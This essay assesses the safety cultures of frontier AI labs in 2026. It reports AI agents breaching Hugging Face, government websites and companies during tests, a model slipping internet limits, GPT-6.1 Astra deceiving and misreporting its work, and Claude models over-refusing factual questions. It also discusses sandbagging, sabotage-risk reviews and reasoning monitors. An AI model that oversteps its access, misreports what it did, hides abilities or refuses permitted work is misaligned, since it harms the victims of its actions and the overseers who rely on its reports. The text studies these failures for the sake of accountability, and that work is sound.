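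The Hugging Face attack, which AI agents carried out during a test of their hacking skills, is the best documented. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Anthropic's breaches also happened during tests, which it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Much less is known about Google. Playtech.ro's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini compromised three companies in the spring. Meta also had an incident in August, but the month alone doesn't show how the company handled it.

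Outsiders often reported incidents first. OpenAI worked out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Google confirmed its case after the press had reported it. According to Bot Mutiny, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says that agents it believes were OpenAI's edited its wikis without approval and may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* reports that in September Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI models, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked American and Australian government websites. At a company on the upper rungs of the ladder, staff would usually find such incidents before the victims did.

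The delays are harder to interpret. The government learned of the Medicare incident twelve weeks after it happened, Google's incident was confirmed after about four months, and Anthropic's first breach was announced after at least three months. A company might take that long because it did not know, or because it knew and kept quiet. Not knowing would mean poor monitoring, which is compatible with the reactive or even the calculative rung, while keeping quiet would be a sign of the pathological rung. It is more plausible that OpenAI did not know about at least some of its incidents, since it has been notifying governments while it works through old records.

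Slow disclosure also keeps other companies from learning from an incident, whatever the reason for the delay. Anthropic's models were breaching real organizations from April and Google's in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. If either company had known and warned its rivals, OpenAI would have had a reason to check its own tests before July. Airlines with the same type of engine could learn from one cracked fan blade because the investigators published their findings.

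### The pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and adjusts to the scores it receives. It announced on August 18 that it had paused this work for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI later told reporters that on that day it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model (Fortune, 2026). METR, Redwood and OpenAI had published their reports on the attack on August 26.

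The next failure came 23 days later, on September 20. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

News agencies disagree about what prompted this second pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), points to the September 20 failure, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), points to the summer's incidents at American government sites. Pausing over the September 20 failure would suggest that OpenAI is more than reactive, because the model had only sent a query to an outside chatbot, with no reported harm, and a reactive company would probably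 have let that pass. But if OpenAI paused because months-old intrusions had become public, it was responding to embarrassment as much as to danger.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. Anthropic said in its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These were the activities most closely related to its breaches, which had happened during cybersecurity tests.

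Pausing work after an accident does not prove that a company has a strong safety culture, even when its rivals keep working. Hudson would also expect a burst of activity after an accident from a reactive company. How the pause ends is better evidence. OpenAI described part of its August pause by its length but set a condition for ending the September one. That is an improvement, because a deadline can arrive before the repairs are finished. The condition is still weak, because it depends on OpenAI's own confidence and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has met it.

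### Whether the fixes reached the cause

A company on the upper rungs would look for the weakness behind its last accident. The September failure is therefore the best available evidence of what OpenAI learned from July, and that evidence is mixed.

Detection had improved by September, when the monitoring system alerted staff to the problem. In July, OpenAI had not discovered that its agents were behind the attack until a week after it ended. But the automatic shut-off failed in September, and staff stopped the run themselves. OpenAI had planned for a control to fail, as Hudson's test requires, but evidently had not made sure that the shut-off would work. The manual stop was the kind of redundancy Robinson asks for, although it was slow and the last layer.

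The search of old records is the strongest evidence that OpenAI has looked beyond the individual case. Bot Mutiny reports that the company is reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI notified the New South Wales government about a state website, the sixth Australian government site on the list. Spending that much to look for more bad news about itself suggests that OpenAI either takes the problem seriously or expects others to find out anyway.

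In the invented example of the five companies, the proactive one also searched its old logs, but without any harm prompting it. In OpenAI's case, the scale of the problem became clear only after a public attack on another company. Its review will find past intrusions, but not necessarily the weaknesses that would allow the next one. OpenAI would not need to read months of records now if it had checked them properly at the time.

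OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company is also strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to do tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators, and improving monitoring to catch worrying behavior earlier in training. These changes go well beyond fixing one flaw, and they may address the cause if it was technical.

Robinson blames pace and staffing, which nothing on the list addresses. He writes that he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. This plausibly explains how a company gets stuck on the reactive rung. Each failure requires urgent repairs from the same people who are needed for the next launch, so nobody has time to ask why the failures keep happening. Pauses relieve this pressure only temporarily.

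He concludes that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the company. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks some already exist. According to Tom's Hardware, he pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents, dismissed Amodei's proposal to slow down as a distraction, and said that labs whose experiments have become unsafe should shut down. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to say little about near misses, which proactive organizations learn from.

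Anthropic's three breaches all happened because the company had set up a test wrongly. It announced all three together, so the later ones don't show that it ignored a lesson it had already learned. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). If that incident happened before the repairs, its disclosure suggests that Anthropic kept searching after the first announcement, but if it happened afterward, the repairs missed something. Too little is known about Google's fixes to judge them, and its late confirmation gives it the weakest disclosure record of the three companies.

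### The dispute over iterative deployment

Robinson's essay reopened an argument about iterative deployment, the method he blames. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, says he regrets helping to spread the idea. He writes that it may have made sense for a while in the days of GPT-3, but not after many deaths tied to AI and with much greater risks ahead. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that Brundage should not regret this. Roon argued that if the world has now learned that AI is too dangerous to scale much further, it learned that through iterative deployment. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

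They disagree less than it seemed. Brundage accepts releasing a model to learn things that can only be learned from experience, but he objects to releasing one with flaws the company already knows about, because that speeds up shipping without teaching anyone anything. He says that because the term covers both practices, it gave people a license to be sloppy.

His distinction helps place a lab on the ladder because it can be applied to each release. If a lab did not know about a flaw and could not have found it by testing, a failure after release is weak evidence about its culture. If staff had reported the flaw and managers launched anyway, the company cares less about safety than a reactive one, which at least intends to fix what goes wrong. Robinson's own description of iterative deployment includes looking for problems, but this is less proactive than it sounds because the public is exposed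 to those problems while the lab looks.

The Hugging Face attack fits neither side's account well. OpenAI had not released the agents involved. It was testing them, as labs do to find dangers before release. Later or more careful launches would not have prevented the attack, although the redundancy Robinson recommends might have. His argument is therefore best read as about OpenAI's general willingness to learn by failing, both in its own test environments and with released products.

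Roon's defense works only while the failures are small enough to learn from. Aviation and nuclear power also learned from their accidents, some of which killed large numbers of people, so an industry can become safer after a reactive stage. Robinson answers that an irreversible loss of control would leave nobody in a position to apply the lesson. The defense also assumes that labs act on what they learn. OpenAI ended its August hold by starting to train a more powerful model, which is hard to reconcile with the lesson roon says the method taught.

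### Open reports and outdated practices

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it did not hide the Hugging Face attack once it knew. It published a technical report, and so did METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations whose findings were embarrassing for the company. Westrum and Hudson would both count this in its favor, because explaining how hundreds of agents came to join an attack means looking for causes in the system rather than for individuals to blame.

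Disclosing an incident is weaker evidence of openness when outsiders already know about it. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI identified its source, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. In the Medicare case, where no victim had gone public, the government waited twelve weeks. Anthropic's July 30 announcement is somewhat better evidence because the company reported its own breaches, although the Hugging Face attack had already drawn attention to the problem.

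Outside investigators also count for more when the company under investigation did not choose them. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's center for testing AI models and now works at Transluce, told the Associated Press that the labs want to choose their own evaluators and set the terms of the audits. He doubts that evaluators working inside a lab would be free to investigate thoroughly. In American aviation, a government agency independent of the airlines writes the accident reports. The AI industry has no equivalent, and Andrew Strait, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that it also has no universal standards for testing its systems. Transluce's own record is more encouraging, since it has tested systems for OpenAI and still made the intrusions into government sites public.

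Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, concedes most of Robinson's criticism. He calls the central point "substantial and correct" and describes Robinson as sober and thoughtful, without an ideological agenda. Achiam thinks practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 can no longer prevent serious incidents, and that every lab has to raise its standards. It counts in OpenAI's favor that an employee can publicly agree with someone who has just denounced the company, although OpenAI had also just dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak.

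If, as Achiam argues, models changed faster than the organizations around them, even a conscientious lab could have fallen behind, and its failures in the summer of 2026 would be a poor guide to its culture. But Robinson credits his former colleagues with seeing early that larger systems would be more capable, and with betting the company on it. People who foresaw this could also have predicted that their safeguards would become inadequate, and a proactive company would have replaced those safeguards before July.

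## The case that the labs are calculative, judged by their threshold-based frameworks

A purely reactive company waits for an accident before it acts, so it would have little use for a frontier safety framework. The large labs published their frameworks before the incidents of 2026, and committed in them to acting on test results before anyone was harmed. The frameworks are therefore the main evidence for placing labs on the calculative rung. The critics discussed below do not use the ladder, so the placement is an inference from their findings.

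### How a threshold framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, set capability thresholds. The frameworks differ in wording but set out much the same procedure: the company chooses the risks, defines the thresholds, tests the model, compares the results with the thresholds, and then adds safeguards or stops.

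A lab starts by choosing which dangers to track. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers five dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). For each danger, the lab works out a threat model, an account of how an AI system could plausibly lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

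The lab then asks what abilities a model would need for that scenario to happen. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them as the smallest set of abilities that would make the scenario possible. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its CBRN-3 threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has two levels in each risk category: High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that bring a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

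The lab next has to test the model. The tests, or evaluations, have to bring out everything the model can do, because an attacker will keep trying after the first answer. Testers may therefore give the model software tools or extra training before they score it. A lab also has to decide how often to test. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks on this point, because version 2.2 of its framework tied new tests both to elapsed time and to growth in computing power. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

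Somebody must then judge whether the results put the model over a threshold. At OpenAI, staff compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide.

If the model is over the threshold, the lab has to add stronger protections against theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work) and against misuse by limiting what users can do with it. At High, OpenAI requires suitable security during development and safeguards before release. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development even if it has no plans to release the model.

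A lab that can't provide adequate safeguards is supposed to stop. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but some are much firmer than others. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at the Critical level, while xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Anthropic promised to pause if necessary in version 2.2 of its framework, but dropped that pledge in version 3, which took effect in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

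### OpenAI's cyber category, from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents this as a precaution. The rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse in place before release. Stelling and colleagues found that the company's framework sets three aims for such safeguards: the model should resist attempts to trick it, OpenAI should notice harmful use, and only vetted customers should get the riskier abilities. OpenAI also rated later models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

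A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary test results and expert assessments.

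OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It also set up automated monitors that read the model's written reasoning whenever it works as an agent, including during training, and call in security staff to interrupt risky activity. The monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

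| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.3-Codex (February), GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6 Cyber (November) |
| When OpenAI requires safeguards | Before release, with security controls during development | Throughout development and before release |
| Controls during development | Security controls suited to the model | Isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger encryption, monitoring that can interrupt the model |
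| Access to the strongest cyber abilities | Vetted customers | At first, a small group of trusted testers or selected customers |

OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days after the Critical rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it within days. OpenAI held back the strongest cyber abilities and conceded that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November it also released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser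 that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity.

This is the best single case for calling OpenAI calculative. Test results led it to stop some of its own work, pay for extra monitoring and withhold abilities that customers wanted, although Astra had not harmed anyone. But OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents less than three weeks before it announced the new controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, cites both the attack and Astra's possible rating as reasons for urgency. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much OpenAI would have done because of the test results alone.

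The framework also left much of the response unspecified. Stelling and colleagues had noted that OpenAI described in detail how it would secure a model at High, but not one at Critical. When Astra approached Critical, the company had to settle many of the details under pressure, whereas a company with complete procedures would have had the list of controls ready. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on the day of the August 18 post, OpenAI also announced it was rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds.

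A more serious problem is that the attack came from a different unreleased model. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the one that broke into Hugging Face had no such rating, possibly because OpenAI had not finished assessing it. The requirement for safeguards throughout development had therefore not taken effect, even though the model was already dangerous. OpenAI says later tests indicate that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had the safeguards it needed but was not applying them to the unreleased model.

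### What the thresholds leave out

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring measurability is sensible, because nobody can apply a threshold without a test. But the rule also lets OpenAI set aside a serious danger because nobody knows how to measure it.

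The treatment of persuasion shows how much a framework depends on which risks the lab chooses to list. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments that year because it considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood". Google DeepMind sets a threshold for harmful manipulation, so the difficulty of measuring it did not force the other two labs to leave it out.

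In May 2026, OpenAI brought back manipulation as a risk category in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet its legal duties. The framework includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. If OpenAI made this change because of the law, it is also calculative behavior, since the company was responding to a rule.

Even for the dangers on the list, a good test result can mislead. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* made this criticism in April 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, but the three speak only for themselves. They examined documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The labs have since replaced at least four of those documents.

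Collman and colleagues point out that a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that builds a working exploit has that ability, but one that fails may have been asked in the wrong way, or may have hidden the ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The labs tend to write as if the result settled the matter. Collman and colleagues add the words they think are missing, inserting "assessed as" where Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models "reaching" a threshold. The distinction matters because a model that wrongly tests below a threshold gets weaker protection, and nobody has a reason to check again.

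They compare a lab to someone crossing a minefield, who has to avoid the mines she can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for the ones she can't. In their view, the labs do best at avoiding the dangers they can detect and hardly try to allow for the rest. They give the example of engineered pathogens. A model might help to make one because it has a deep practical knowledge of biology. It might also manage without that knowledge if it were good enough at learning new skills, or at long-term planning and delegation. A lab that tests only for knowledge of biology could miss the other two routes.

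Collman and colleagues contrast this with the petroleum industry, where the safety culture ladder comes from. Oil companies often separate "known" risks, which they have formally documented, from "unknown" ones, which the organization did not expect even if some employee did. When they investigate an incident or a near miss, they try to turn unknown risks into known ones.

SaferAI's near-zero scores for seeking out unidentified risks support this, and even the partial exceptions are weak. Amazon and G42 signal that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, may reveal new risks. NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". The published commitments don't require labs to look for risks beyond those they have already listed, though a lab could still do so without promising it.

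### How much risk is acceptable

A complete risk calculation would also include how much risk a lab will accept. Collman and colleagues want each lab to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say how much of it is acceptable, and explain the figures. None of the five frameworks they read did this.

Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in all twelve frameworks. Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to take, with only 22%. OpenAI scored 16%. xAI sets a figure for misuse (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks) but none for loss of control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a size but no probability, so it can't be used to decide whether a launch is acceptable, since any powerful model has some chance of causing harm on that scale.

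The thresholds and safeguards are also vague. Many companies refer to "meaningful uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, without specifying what counts as meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI research is more exact. A model reaches it if, for several months in a row, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. No company gives a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a limit on how often attempts to trick the model succeed. OpenAI may have filled part of the gap since then, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

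Collman and colleagues expect and want people to dispute any numbers the labs publish. They argue that a guess others can criticize is better than a hidden assumption that the risk is low. This argument is persuasive for dangers someone can describe, but much less so for unknown ones, where a made-up probability could reassure managers who already trust figures too much. Collman and colleagues also believe that frontier AI research is very likely to cause extinction, so better documentation would probably not satisfy them, although they say readers need not share this belief to see the weaknesses.

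If the labs took this advice, they would mostly become better at being calculative, but one part of it fits a higher rung of the ladder. Collman and colleagues think that mature industries assume "we have probably missed something important", which is very similar to the chronic unease that Hudson associates with the generative rung.

### Disasters at companies that followed their procedures

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that a company can complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. Their title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Deviance becomes normal when people depart from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to see the departure as acceptable, which can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest.

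They describe four causes: pressure to deliver makes safety work seem like an obstacle, people mistake past success for proof of safety, warnings get lost between departments, and outside overseers grow too close to the companies they oversee.

In the years before Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers repeatedly found erosion in the rubber seals of its booster rockets. They documented it openly, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold could make the seals fail. By then they had to prove the launch unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove it safe. They were overruled, and all seven astronauts died.

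Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had for years improvised workarounds for small faults. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing readings, and the operators acted on a wrong picture of the reactor. Their training had covered the faults they expected, but not this combination.

Boeing's 737 MAX is the closest parallel to a threshold framework. The company fitted larger engines to an old airframe and added software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. During development it gave the software more power and let it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the American aviation regulator, whose managers overruled agency engineers who objected. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019.

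The three cases don't support the claim about compliance equally well. NASA and Boeing put their decisions through approved reviews, but the operators at Three Mile Island had moved away from their written procedures, which is closer to the shortcuts the IAEA warns about than to full compliance. Barkett and colleagues also picked organizations that had disasters, so the cases can't show how often companies with similar habits avoid one. They acknowledge this and say their cases explain only how the process works.

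The paper identifies all four causes in frontier AI. The labs compete hard, and they treat a launch without an accident as support for both the model and its tests. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on launches. The labs also define, conduct and enforce their own evaluations, much as Boeing certified its own plane. This last point is the most convincing because anyone can check it in the frameworks. It is much harder to see how well warnings are passed on inside a lab, and the paper relies partly on public statements by researchers who left.

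This may be related to the self-satisfaction that Hudson finds in calculative companies. A threshold framework could encourage it, since each model that passes seems to confirm that the tests work. But in September OpenAI decided that a model had crossed a threshold, which we would not expect if standards were drifting.

Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it, since the labs might instead be learning under difficult conditions. They also grant that people in AI safety are far more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing were. They suggest distinguishing the two explanations by what prompts a lab to revise its framework. A lab that is learning would revise it after new safety findings, while one that is drifting would do so after moves by its competitors.

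### Whether the frameworks fit the calculative rung

Someone who rates the labs more highly could object that they set their thresholds before any harm had occurred. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when its models were still far from the levels it described. Hudson's calculative companies rely on past experience, but the labs had no past AI catastrophe to learn from, so they had to imagine one. Meta describes concrete scenarios, such as an AI system that breaks into a well-protected company network and carries out the whole attack by itself.

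The labs deserve credit for this foresight, which a reactive company would not have shown. But it is not enough to place them on the proactive rung, because a calculative company also prepares for hazards it can name. In their frameworks, the labs commit to very little searching for hazards they have not already listed.

The opposite objection is that the frameworks are too vague to count as calculative. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the second version's clearer structure but complains that its sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The Critical threshold for cybersecurity similarly refers to "many" well-protected systems without giving a number, and OpenAI took more than three weeks to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating.

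Anthropic and OpenAI also left room to relax their safeguards, since both wrote that they might judge them partly by what competitors do. This makes their thresholds poor limits, because they can move with the least careful competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, its own model would add little risk, and it might then lower its requirements.

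Vague wording alone doesn't rule out the calculative rung, since some procedures at Hudson's calculative companies were surely vague too. Whether a result has consequences matters more, and Astra's rating had them even though the threshold was imprecise. This objection is much stronger at xAI, where reviewers found no procedure linking a threshold to a release decision.

Finally, this case uses documents to place organizations on the ladder. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that is careful but writes little down, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. For most labs, then, the frameworks show only that the company has built some of the systems of a calculative organization. OpenAI's cyber category is the best public evidence that any lab has used such systems.

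### Frameworks that guide decisions and frameworks that record them

A lab can complete all the paperwork its framework requires and still make its decisions on other grounds. If managers choose a launch date and staff then write a report to justify it, the framework only documents the decision. The paperwork could look the same if the framework had shaped the decision, so an outsider has to check whether the assessment came before the decision and what the lab gave up as a result.

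One sign of a lab's safety culture is whether it decided how to respond before it saw the test results. OpenAI had promised safeguards at its Critical threshold but had left many of the details open. xAI did worse. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. They don't show that xAI removed the thresholds for this reason, but thresholds removed after a model exceeded them can't have guided the lab's response.

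The burden of proof also matters. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a model advance to the next stage only when someone has shown that it is safe. Under the opposite rule, which led NASA to launch Challenger, a model advances unless someone proves that it is dangerous. OpenAI moved toward the stricter rule in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before each new stage and that OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. These reviews guide decisions only if they sometimes stop a model from advancing.

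The two-day gap between Astra's Critical rating and its release fits either reading. OpenAI might have fixed the date first and finished the paperwork in time, or it might have spent the weeks since August 7 building what the rating would require and released the model when that was ready. Dated internal records would settle the matter by showing when managers chose the launch date, when the Safety Advisory Group saw the evidence, and whether the safeguards failed any test before release.

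GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety findings can change a decision at OpenAI, because the company planned to release it in October and then held it back. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Tracked Categories measure what a model is capable of, not whether it behaves this way. OpenAI therefore gave up a planned launch over a danger that its thresholds were not built to measure, which is more than a strictly calculative company would have done.

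## The case that some labs are partly proactive

OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched for weaknesses in their models, sometimes voluntarily, and in 2026 each held back a model because of what it found. Placing either lab on the proactive rung is again a reader's inference. That inference is strongest where a company acted before any harm occurred, gave something up, and fixed what it found.

| What set it going | Action | What the lab gave up | Who outside could check |
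|---|---|---|---|
| The labs' own initiative | OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models (summer 2025) | Staff time, and control over what a rival published about its models | Each other |
| Worry about a release it could not undo | OpenAI postpones a downloadable model (summer 2025) | A launch about a week away | Nobody |
| Practice for a rule not yet in force | Anthropic reports on the risk of sabotage by its models (October 2025) | Staff time, and secrecy toward the reviewer | METR |
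| The lab's own test results | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | General sales of its best model | Partners could test the model but had no say in the decision |
| The lab's own test results, soon after an incident | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | An October launch | Nobody |
| Incidents and public pressure | Both labs admit outside evaluators (from October 2026) | Some control over what outsiders see and publish | The evaluators, within agreed limits |

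### Tests and reports that no incident prompted

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's side of the exchange and gives blind spots as the reason for taking part. Companies do much of their testing of model behavior in private and publish it late or never, so one team can easily miss what another would notice.

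Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and each published some results in which its rival's models beat its own, so publicity is an unlikely motive. Anthropic had an AI agent play the user in thousands of simulated conversations, with some of OpenAI's safety filters relaxed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with bomb recipes, plans for terrorist attacks and spyware, usually after a simple direct request, but o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's best public models. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were the best at following a developer's rules when a user's request conflicted with them. However, the Claude models were easier than o3 to trick out of their safeguards, and they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

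The exchange came late, since the public was already using the models it covered. OpenAI replied that it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic raised, though it valued the tests of less conventional behavior, such as a model reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. The cooperation was also fragile. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use.

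OpenAI postponed a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests because released weights "can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. One would expect this kind of worry from a lab on the proactive rung. But Altman named no particular finding, and a company that was merely behind schedule could give the same explanation.

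Anthropic's work on sabotage is better documented. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the company's released models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. They wrote the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. Preparing for a rule is close to calculative behavior, but a strictly calculative company would have waited until the rule applied.

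Anthropic also gave METR unredacted drafts, and METR published its own assessment in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, so the review would have been a weak defense against a lab that wanted to deceive METR.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a second sabotage report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was mostly presented clearly, but that more analysis would help in places. In May, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, in which Anthropic argued that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

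That disagreement is some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favor. A company that only wanted an endorsement would not show confidential material to a reviewer who could publicly reject its argument. The review did lead to changes, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. But Opus 4.6 had been out since February, so by May METR could improve the argument for releasing the model but could no longer affect the release.

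### Two models held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not put it on general sale. The company had found the model "strikingly capable" of identifying and exploiting flaws in existing software, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public.

Anthropic gave members of a consortium called Project Glasswing access so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had a similar tool. WaveSpeed lists twelve founding members, including Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. About 40 operators of critical infrastructure also got access, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*.

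This fits the proactive rung better than anything else in the table, because Anthropic looked for a danger, found one, and helped others fix the weaknesses that created it. The partners could check whether the model was as capable as Anthropic claimed. Nobody outside the company reviewed its decision about who should have access, though in this case it chose the cautious option.

Anthropic sacrificed less than it appears to have by withholding the model from general sale. Claude Fast, a site that sells tools for Anthropic's products, says partners paid five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7. WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic's "eventual goal" of letting customers use models of this class at scale, so the company had only postponed wider sales. Calling a model too dangerous to sell widely is also good publicity for the company that built it.

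A more serious reservation is about Anthropic's own testing. Also in April, its models first broke into other organizations' systems, during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. Anthropic had thought hard about what customers might do with a powerful model but had been less careful about what its models might do in its own tests, whereas a proactive company would have looked for both risks.

In internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor, and it sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users about its work.

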